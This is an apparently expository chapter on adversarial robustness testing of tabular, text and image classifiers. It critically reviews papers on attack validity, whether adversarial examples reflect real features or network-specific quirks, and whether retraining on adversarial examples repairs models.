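Silva's team used AURORA to measure how much impossible rows distort a robustness test. They attacked a CatBoost model, a tree ensemble like XGBoost. The model sorts network traffic into four classes using four columns: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. It classified 99.3% of 1,000 test rows correctly before any attack.

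They ran three of the attacks in two versions. The original version ignores the rules of tabular data. The constrained version repairs the finished row by rounding whole-number columns and, in each one-hot group, setting the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. A fourth attack, A2PM, already accounts for column types. The table shows the results when any wrong class counted as a success.

| Attack | Predictions changed | After AURORA's discount | Distance | Seconds |
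|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 42.9% | 42.9% | 4.0 | 196 |
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 0.12% | 147.2 | 193 |
| Boundary Attack, constrained | 9.4% | 10.2% | 2.0 | 422 |
| Boundary Attack, original | 68.8% | 0.1% | 147.2 | 420 |
| ZOO, either version | 0% | 0% | 0 | 2 |

The original HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in the columns for connection state, which should contain only 0 or 1. ZOO probably failed because it relies on estimated gradients, which are nearly always zero for a tree model. (The 10.2% for Boundary Attack must be a mistake, because the discount can only lower a figure.)

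The 0.12% is a penalised score, not the share of rows that were both valid and misclassified. AURORA measures the distance D between the original and altered rows by combining the scaled change in the numerical columns with the number of one-hot entries that differ. It then compares D with a threshold T, which was about 4 here. When D is more than twice T, each changed prediction counts for only

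T / (20(D − 1.5T)).

With D at 147.2 and T at 4.03, that is 0.0014, and multiplying it by 81.8% gives about 0.12%. The calculation uses a median distance for the whole attack, so it would hide a few valid failures among the 818 changed predictions.

The threshold is also generous. It allows 2 for every categorical column, so a row can switch both its protocol and its connection state without any discount. The distance of 4.0 for the constrained HopSkipJump suggests that its typical row switched both. Some of these rows may be impossible. AURORA doesn't check relations between columns as MOEVA does, so it would accept a row that combined UDP with a reset, even though resets end TCP connections and don't exist in UDP. Silva and colleagues also didn't check whether the altered traffic still belonged to its original class, so the share of real faults may be well below the 42.9% and 89.2% in the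 table.

AURORA combines its results into a robustness score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − (targeted success + changed predictions + relative drop in accuracy) / 3.

AURORA discounts the first two quantities for distance, but not the third, the drop in accuracy. The worst-case score uses the strongest result for each quantity. With A2PM and the constrained attacks, these results were 84.5%, 89.2% and 88.6%, for a score of 13, which AURORA labels "not robust". With the original attacks, they were 0.14%, 0.12% and 81.1%, for a score of 73, or "robust". Nearly all of the 27 points lost came from the drop in accuracy. If AURORA had discounted the drop too, the same fragile model would have scored almost 100.

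A developer therefore needs an attack that can find possible rows, as well as a way to discard impossible ones. The experiment doesn't show which attack is best in general, because it covers one model with four columns and doesn't include a genetic algorithm.

### Sentences that change meaning

Attacks on text usually use automatic checks to preserve the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people to test these checks. They ran nine word-based attacks against classifiers of film and service reviews, and collected 25,283 texts that caused errors. The survey used more than 3,000 original and altered texts, none longer than 50 words. In the first part, each person read five altered and five unaltered texts in mixed order, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a computer had changed it.

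| Attack | Search method | People chose the original label | People suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | Genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| IGA | Genetic algorithm | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| PSO | Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| Kuleshov | One swap at a time | 86.8% | 63.9% |
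| PWWS | One swap at a time | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| TextFooler | One swap at a time | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| All altered texts | – | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

There were only two labels, so anyone who rejected the original label agreed with the classifier's supposedly wrong answer. This happened for 28% of the altered texts. People also rejected the label of 11% of the unaltered texts, so some of that 28% is ordinary disagreement about reviews, and the attacks account for the other 17 percentage points.

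People were not significantly less accurate at labelling texts altered by FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler than at labelling unaltered texts. Evolutionary search can't be the reason, because two of these four attacks don't use it, and people chose the original label far less often for texts altered by PSO, which does. The source of the replacement words probably matters more. FGA, a faster version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, uses near-synonyms, whereas a masked language model may suggest "bad" in place of "good". For BAE and CLARE, which use masked language models, people chose the original label only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

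Limiting the number of changed words doesn't solve the problem. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changes and whether people kept the original label, presumably because one badly chosen word can reverse a review. More changes did make people more suspicious and the meaning less clear. Automatic grammar checks were also unreliable. The grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who saw the original and altered versions together reported new errors in 40.6%.

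Even when people knew how many words had changed, they picked out only about half of them. That matters to someone sending spam or fake news, who needs readers not to notice the changes. For debugging, an altered negative review is a fair test only if it is still clearly negative, however awkward or fluent it sounds.

The percentages could differ in an ordinary run of these attacks, because the survey deliberately included equal numbers of texts with few and many changes. It also covered only sentiment, not tasks such as entailment, where changing one word more easily alters the correct answer.

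### Images that change class

An image can be realistic without revealing a fault in the classifier. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for a classifier of animals. A 5 altered until it is clearly a 6 is still valid for a classifier of digits, but the classifier is correct to label it 6.

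They tested five tools, each of which had to turn an image of a 5 or a pizza into one that the classifier got wrong. In total, 220 people judged the images, two for each image. The table, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many reported failures the judges confirmed as valid images of the original class. Images whose validity the two judges disagreed about count as unconfirmed.

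| Tool | What it changes | Handwritten digits, of 100 | House numbers, of 100 | Pizzas, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 98 | 35 | 19 |
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 69 | 41 | 17 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generator | 50 | 28 | 20 |
| Sinvad | A generator's codes | 56 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepJanus | Curves that describe the digit | 89 | 4 | – |

DLFuzz, which makes slight changes to pixels, kept the most labels overall. Sinvad's results on house numbers are the clearest example of a label changing unnoticed. The two judges agreed about the validity of 74 of its images, and 67 of those were recognisable house numbers, but only about six still showed a 5. A generator can produce every digit, so a search through its codes can reach a 6 as easily as a 5 that the classifier misreads.

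Developers can check validity automatically by training a VAE on the classifier's own training data and rejecting images that it reproduces badly. Riccio and Tonella compared two such checks with people's judgments and found 78% agreement. Both checks rejected 65% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, mostly because the background was no longer completely black, although people judged 81% of the digits valid. Both accepted every ImageNet image, including some generated by Sinvad that people couldn't recognise as any real object. Neither check can detect a changed label, because a digit that has been altered into a clear 6 still looks like the training data.

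*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam et al., 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models more directly by using the same genetic algorithm to search the codes of each. The algorithm keeps the ten best of 25 codes, replaces the rest through crossover and mutation, and doubles the mutation size whenever the best score stops improving. It stops at the first image the classifier gets wrong. Each generator started with 100 images, and the search used only those the classifier had labelled correctly.

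The table gives the number of failures with the larger of two starting mutation sizes, then the number that people confirmed as valid and still in the original class.

| Data | VAE: reported, confirmed | GAN: reported, confirmed | Diffusion: reported, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 36 | 96, 42 | 87, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 8 | 83, 15 | 95, 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39, 4 | 69, 5 | 87, 37 |
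| ImageNet, teddy bears | 14, 9 | 85, 23 | 87, 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 25, 15 | 99, 44 | 73, 63 |

Only about a third of the 1,104 reported failures passed the check. Diffusion models did best on photographs of objects, and GANs on digits. According to the paper's text, diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven. The VAE's low counts for ImageNet are partly due to its poor starting images, since the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears.

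Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations harm validity or labels. That may be true on average, but for diffusion on house numbers, larger mutations raised the number of reported failures from 66 to 95 and lowered the number confirmed from 15 to 4, so a developer who counted only reported failures would have chosen the worse setting.

False alarms also take up people's time. On CIFAR-10, someone would have to look at about 14 of the GAN's failures to find a real one, compared with two or three of the diffusion model's. But the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds per image, about a thousand times as long as the GAN. Labelling whole clusters at once, as Defuse does, would reduce the human work.

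Small pixel changes avoid most false alarms, but Riccio and Tonella consider them more useful for testing security than ordinary behaviour, because a working camera would rarely produce such noise.

### Patterns that people don't see

A model's mistake on an altered image may not be random, even when the image is valid and its correct label hasn't changed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the model has often learned a pattern that does predict the label, though people don't notice it and a small change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that works equally well.

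Their definitions use two classes, with y equal to 1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if, on average, it points towards the right class:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero.

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change d:

E[min over d of y·f(x + d)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

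Suppose one feature has an average of 0.9 in the first formula, and the worst change lowers it by 0.1, to 0.8. It still points to the right class. Another feature has an average of 0.2, and the worst change lowers it by 0.5, to −0.3. This second feature helps on ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack, so it is useful but not robust.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

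1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class at random, such as "ship".
2. Use a gradient attack to make small changes until a trained network classifies the dog as a ship.
3. Label the altered image "ship".
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, and the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If the changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing about real ships.

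A harder version relabels each class as the next one in the list, so that every dog becomes a "frog". The visible content is now misleading, because a network that learns to call dog shapes "frog" will get real dogs wrong. The new network still scored 33.4%, so the altered pixels must have carried information about real frogs. This also explains why adversarial examples often fool several models, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns.

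### Replies to the argument

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim to explain every adversarial example, and they acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran. He altered images to fool one network while other networks trained in the same way still classified them correctly. A new network trained on these images, with the wrong labels, did not learn to classify ordinary images. The alterations exploited a quirk of the first network, which is much closer to what a programmer means by a bug.

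Crawford and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They train four more copies of the network from different random starting values and average their outputs. For an original image x and its altered version x′, they compute

r = (distance between the copies' outputs for x and x′) / (typical distance for unaltered images of the two classes).

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If r is near 1, the copies respond as they would if the image really had changed class, so the attack has used a pattern they share. If r is near 0, the failure is specific to one network. The table shows the results for PGD on CIFAR-10.

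| Limit per pixel | Ordinary network: accuracy left | Ordinary network: failures with r below 0.1 | Trained on adversarial examples: accuracy left | Trained on adversarial examples: failures with r below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
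| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

At the common limit of 8/255, almost every failure of the ordinary network used shared patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect, but at 1/255 most were specific to the network. So each explanation is right for some examples, and the distance limit affects which kind a search finds. Crawford and colleagues expect many examples to fall between the two kinds. They also warn that the measure may not work where repeated training runs produce very different networks.

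In another reply, Ang Li and colleagues (2023) question whether patterns that survive small changes are enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues had built a second training set that mainly contained such patterns, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network kept 42.2% accuracy with changes limited to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. A network trained directly on adversarial examples kept 61.6% at the larger limit. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the weaker network's failures again involved shared patterns, so they attribute the gap to fragile patterns returning during training.

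People may also see these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images. This doesn't make the computer's label correct, because people can guess a computer's answer without believing it.

### Finding the cause

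The measurement by Crawford and colleagues helps someone debugging an image classifier find the cause of a failure. If copies of the network share the failure, retraining from a new random start is unlikely to remove it, and the developer should look at the training data and at what the training rewards. If the copies don't share it, the fault is specific to that network.

A test that takes less computation is to flip, crop, slightly rotate or recolour the failing image and query the network again. It needs no extra networks, but it works only if the original training included the same random alterations. When Crawford and colleagues tried it, 85.7% of images made to fool only one network went back to the correct label, while 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label. Another useful check is to compare the attack with random noise, as Nassiri and colleagues did for tables.

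Whether a shared pattern counts as a fault depends on what the model is supposed to do. If the specification requires that changes too small to see leave the answer unchanged, every confirmed adversarial example violates it, however well the pattern predicts labels. If the model only has to be accurate on images like those in the test set, removing the pattern could make it less accurate. The pattern becomes a practical problem if it comes from something that may change, such as the camera or the image compression method.

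These experiments all used image networks, but the question is easier to answer for tables. Hall's credit model relied heavily on the latest repayment status, which does help to predict default. Someone who knows lending can judge whether the model gave that column too much weight, but an expert can judge little about a nameless pattern spread over thousands of pixels.

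## Do the examples found help to repair the model?

The obvious way to use a confirmed failure is to add it to the training data with its correct label and retrain the model. This often helps, but a retrained model can also pass the next test because it gives the same answer to almost every input, or because the search for adversarial examples became harder while the model changed little.

### Training on the worst case

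Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data as low as possible. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that any allowed change can cause:

min over θ of E[max over d ∈ D(x) of L(θ, x + d, y)].

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is training. In the FGSM example, the linear model had weights of (2, −1, 3), and the worst change of 0.1 per input lowered its score from 0.1 to −0.5. With weights of (2, −0.5, 1) and a bias of −0.5, the worst change lowers the score for the same input only from 0.45 to 0.1, so the prediction stays correct. Adversarial training moves the weights in this direction as far as the other training examples allow.

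*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes adversarial training from two less demanding methods. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the model as its parameters change, which takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as normal training. Adversarial retraining attacks the finished model once, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the original data and trains again. Adversarial fine-tuning trains normally for a while, then continues on adversarial examples alone.

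Adversarial training requires repeated attacks on the model, and gradient attacks are fast enough for this, but evolutionary search usually isn't. On malware data, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 0.002 seconds per example for PGD, a gradient attack, and 36 seconds for MOEVA, the genetic attack on tables.

For someone debugging a model, retraining is part of a loop:

1. Search for failures starting from training rows, and keep other rows aside for the final test.
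2. Discard impossible inputs and confirm the correct label of the rest.
3. Retrain on the original data plus the confirmed failures.
4. Measure the new model's ordinary accuracy on each class separately.
5. Search again from the rows kept aside, with more time, a larger distance limit and at least one attack that played no part in step 1.

Some failures are specific to one trained network, so a useful control is a second copy of the model, retrained from a new random start without the failures in its training data.

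### Retraining on rows from each attack

Simonetto and colleagues compared rows from MOEVA with rows from C-PGD, their gradient attack with penalties for broken rules. They retrained the neural network for the LCLD loan data on equal numbers of rows from each attack, made from the same starting rows. The table shows how often each attack then succeeded on test loans.

| Added training rows | C-PGD succeeds | MOEVA succeeds |
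|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| From C-PGD | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| From MOEVA | 2.70% | 85.20% |

MOEVA's rows gave better protection than C-PGD's, even against C-PGD itself, so the network learned to resist more than the attack that had produced its training rows. The comparison leaves out MOEVA's ability to supply rows from far more loans, because it used only starting rows on which both attacks had succeeded.

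MOEVA still fooled the retrained network on most loans. Part of the reason may be that the distance limit was 0.05 for the training rows and 0.2 for the test, so the network had not been trained on changes as large as those in the test. Using 94,000 training rows, about three times as many, helped only a little, and MOEVA's success rate was still 82.00%.

On the CTU-13 network traffic data, retraining the network on the adversarial rows MOEVA found cut MOEVA's success rate from 100% to 0.8%. C-PGD had never succeeded on this data, so it couldn't provide a second test of the retrained network. A longer MOEVA search would be a sensible check, because another network on the same data looked robust after 100 generations but failed after 200.

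The results for random forests varied just as widely. The last two columns of this table involve a second defence, which adds new columns to the data.

| Data | No defence | Retrained on MOEVA's rows | New columns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| CTU-13 | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |
| Malware | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| Web addresses | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |

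The drop to 3.90% on the loans does not establish that retraining repaired the forest, because MOEVA is not a reliable test of loan forests. When Djilani and colleagues attacked a forest on this data, rows made for a neural network fooled it far more often than a direct search did. The retrained forest should also be tested on such rows. On malware, retraining made almost no difference, perhaps because the search had so many other columns to change.

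All the added rows also have the same label, such as "default", because the attacks start only from the unwanted class. A model can fit them by predicting "default" more often for everyone. The success rate doesn't measure this, and Simonetto and colleagues don't report how the retrained models did on ordinary rows.

### New columns as a defence

The second defence adds columns that are hard for an attack to keep consistent. Each new column combines two existing ones, f₁ and f₂, using their averages m₁ and m₂ in the training data:

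new column = (f₁ ≥ m₁) XOR (f₂ ≥ m₂).

XOR, the exclusive or, is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the average loan is 15,000, the average income is 75,000, and a new column holds the XOR of whether the loan and the income are above average. A loan of 14,900 to someone earning 60,000 has a 0 in that column. If an attack raises the loan to 15,100, it must also change the 0 to a 1, or the row breaks a rule. XOR has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack can't use the gradient to make this matching change. Simonetto and colleagues built the new columns from pairs of the most important columns that an attacker can change.

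On the loan network, the new columns cut MOEVA's success rate from 97.48% to 80.43% and C-PGD's to zero. On the CTU-13 network, they cut MOEVA's from 100% to zero. Combining the new columns with retraining on 94,000 rows lowered MOEVA's success rate on the loan network to about 77%.

There is good reason to doubt that adding the new columns repairs the model. They are calculated from the old ones, so every loan that was possible before is still possible if the new values are filled in correctly. In a real system the bank would calculate these values itself, so an applicant wouldn't have to make them match the old columns. If fewer attacks succeed, either the model has improved or the attacks have become harder for some other reason.

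One such reason may be the way the test measures distance. The paper doesn't make clear whether the distance includes the new columns, but if it does, changing one from 0 to 1 adds a distance of 1, and the limit on the loan data is 0.2. Any change that moves a loan across one of the averages could then exceed the limit, even if the same change was within it before the columns were added. For CTU-13, the published formula for the number of pairs gives 171 new columns, made from 19 old ones. Moving a single old column across its average would change 18 new ones, a distance of √18, or about 4.24, and the limit is 4. MOEVA's success rate could therefore have fallen to zero even if none of the network's faults had been repaired.

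Another result also suggests that the new columns hinder MOEVA's search more than they repair the model. When examples were counted whether or not they obeyed the rules, MOEVA still got wrong answers for 93.33% of the loans with the new columns in place, compared with 89.00% after retraining on 94,000 rows. A fairer test, which has not yet been run, would have MOEVA recalculate the new columns for every candidate and measure distance on the original columns only.

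### When retraining breaks the model

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network on examples from PGD, then attacked them with the combined attack, CAA. After this training, the TabNet network's accuracy on loan defaults, the attacked class, had fallen from 67.4% to 0.0% even before the attack.

*Tabular Bench* also gives the accuracy on all rows. Each pair of figures in this table compares ordinary training with adversarial training.

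| Network | Data | Attacked class, no attack | Attacked class, under CAA | All rows, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | LCLD | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 64.1% → 62.8% |
| STG | LCLD | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 64.6% → 78.8% |
| TabNet | LCLD | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 65.6% → 79.9% |
| TabNet | Web addresses | 93.4% → 99.5% | 11.0% → 91.8% | 94.6% → 70.0% |
| TabNet | WiDS | 79.8% → 98.4% | 5.3% → 58.4% | 77.7% → 10.4% |

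TabNet's overall accuracy on the loans rose to 79.9% because the network now approved every loan, and borrowers repaid about 80% of them. On the web addresses, TabNet has the highest accuracy under attack in the table, but it achieved this by flagging about 59% of the legitimate addresses as phishing. On WiDS, the intensive care data, it predicted death for nearly every patient.

RLN is the clearest success. It went from failing on every attacked loan to resisting most attacks, while its ordinary accuracy hardly changed. A developer who looked only at accuracy under attack would have ranked TabNet's phishing detector higher, even though that detector was useless.

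Some of the broken networks may be easier to fix than they seem. On WiDS, the retrained TabNet still scored 0.835 for ranking patients by risk (guessing scores 0.5), down from 0.870 before retraining, but its decision threshold was badly wrong for its new probabilities. Moving the threshold might restore a sensible balance, but the developer would then have to repeat the attack.

### Two hundred networks

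Simonetto and colleagues trained more than 200 networks for *Tabular Bench*, with and without adversarial training and with several kinds of synthetic data. Five trained generators produced synthetic rows, and a sixth method, Cutmix, made them by mixing half the columns of two rows from the same class. During adversarial training, half of the rows attacked were real and half were synthetic.

Trained generators can help repair a model even when they are poor attackers. On the loan data, adversarial training alone raised the VIME network's accuracy under attack only from 2.4% to 10.4%. Adding rows from the generator TVAE raised it to 66.1%, while overall accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 62.8%. Rows from CTGAN raised accuracy under attack further, to 76.8%, but overall accuracy dropped to 53.5%, with many more false alarms.

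No kind of synthetic data was best in all 20 combinations of network and dataset. Cutmix, by far the simplest, was best most often, in 7 of the 20, so it is a reasonable first thing to try.

Simonetto and colleagues also found that after adversarial training, networks with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be more robust. On the loans, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.76. But the ordinary accuracy in their detailed results covers only the attacked class. A network that predicts default more readily will do better on that class with or without an attack, which may explain part of the correlation.

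A more recent method repairs a tabular foundation model without changing its parameters. Djilani and colleagues gradually replaced the labelled rows in the model's context with adversarial versions. The min–max problem is the same, except that the minimum is over the context instead of the parameters. On the loan data, this raised accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 41.2% and worked better than adversarial fine-tuning of the parameters.

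Djilani and colleagues note that an adversarially trained STG network reached 81.5%. That may be a misleading target, because the STG network in *Tabular Bench* with almost the same figure, 81.2%, classified only 50.5% of all loans correctly when not under attack.

### Do the training examples have to be realistic?

The rows PGD generates usually break the rules between columns, but training on them still protected RLN against attacks that obey those rules. If this worked generally, developers could avoid running slow searches and writing rules.

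Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the idea on text, network traffic and malware. For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on examples from one of two attacks. DeepWordBug makes typos, such as "pKorly" for "poorly", and TextFooler swaps in synonyms. They then attacked the fine-tuned classifiers with PWWS, another synonym attack, which neither classifier had seen in training. The table shows the accuracy that remained after this attack.

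| Data | Ordinary training | With DeepWordBug | With TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

The typos helped, but less than the synonyms, even after 20 rounds of training with DeepWordBug instead of 5. Even the better classifiers failed on more than half the texts. Synonym swaps can also change a text's meaning, in which case fine-tuning teaches the classifier the wrong label.

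For network traffic, FENCE was the realistic attack. It follows gradients and adjusts related columns together. For one of three botnets, adversarial training on the invalid rows generated by PGD reduced FENCE's success rate against the detector from 100% to 0%, and the results were equally good for the other two. Both attacks relied most on the same column, the number of bytes sent through port 443, so PGD's rows exposed the weakness that FENCE exploits.

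These perfect scores may overstate how robust the detector is. The test attack was another gradient attack, and MOEVA has fooled networks on CTU-13 that CAPGD couldn't. Dyrmishi and colleagues also measured ordinary performance by how well the detector ranks traffic, which doesn't depend on the decision threshold. A detector that flagged everything as a botnet could therefore have scored 100% without its ranking getting any worse.

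Malware gave the opposite result. The realistic attack, AIMED, is a genetic algorithm that alters real Windows program files and runs them to confirm that they still work. A random forest classified 76.25% of AIMED's files correctly. After retraining on 1,500 examples from each attack, the figures were:

- PGD: 76.83%
- MOEVA: 75.75%
- MOEVA without the rules: 75.35%
- AIMED: 95.24%

All of MOEVA's rows obeyed the known rules, but nothing guaranteed that a working program could produce them. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 didn't help either. So the kind of search matters less than which columns it changes. AIMED and MOEVA are both genetic algorithms, but AIMED often altered the columns for imported functions, while MOEVA mostly altered byte frequencies.

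AIMED's changes were also much larger, averaging 42.26 relative to the distance to the nearest harmless program, compared with 0.02 for MOEVA and PGD. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of size. The published table gives MOEVA an implausible standard deviation of 629 and AIMED one of zero. The two are probably swapped, in which case a few extreme files may have inflated AIMED's average. Because Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only with AIMED, the forest may have learned patterns specific to that attack.

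They conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples doesn't help, adding more never will. They tested only up to four times the original number, so "never" is too strong. It is still good practice to run a small trial by making a few hundred realistic examples, retraining the model on easily generated unrealistic ones, and checking whether it then fails on fewer of the realistic ones.

### Other uses for a failure

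A confirmed failure can become a regression test, which every new version of the model must pass before release. The developer should save the starting row and the search settings along with the failing row, so that the search can be repeated. Repeating the search is a better test than rechecking the failing row, because a new version may classify that row correctly and still fail on a nearly identical one.

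Some adversarial examples are easier to stop before they reach the model, although this doesn't repair the model itself. A spelling corrector caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts, but only 7.31% of TextFooler's. For tables, *Tabular Bench* describes a monitoring system that sets aside any row that breaks a relation between columns. Such a system would catch the invented loan with the wrong instalment, but not the rows that MOEVA counts as successes, since those obey every known rule.

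If the failure contradicts what people know about the subject, they can build that knowledge into the model. A monotonicity constraint lets a prediction move in only one direction as a column's value rises. In Hall's credit model, it would prevent the predicted risk of default from falling when a customer gets further behind on payments and nothing else changes. XGBoost can enforce this during training by rejecting splits that would break the constraint. Unlike retraining on adversarial examples, this removes the fault for every possible row, including those no search has tried. The constraint only makes sense where the direction is certain, and it doesn't fix faults in other columns.

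The failures can also show which real data to collect. If a classifier misreads faint 5s, collecting more photographs of faint 5s avoids any doubt about whether a generated image still shows a 5. The only examples that helped the malware forest were altered programs that still ran. Real records take longer to gather than altered ones, but they are known to be possible.
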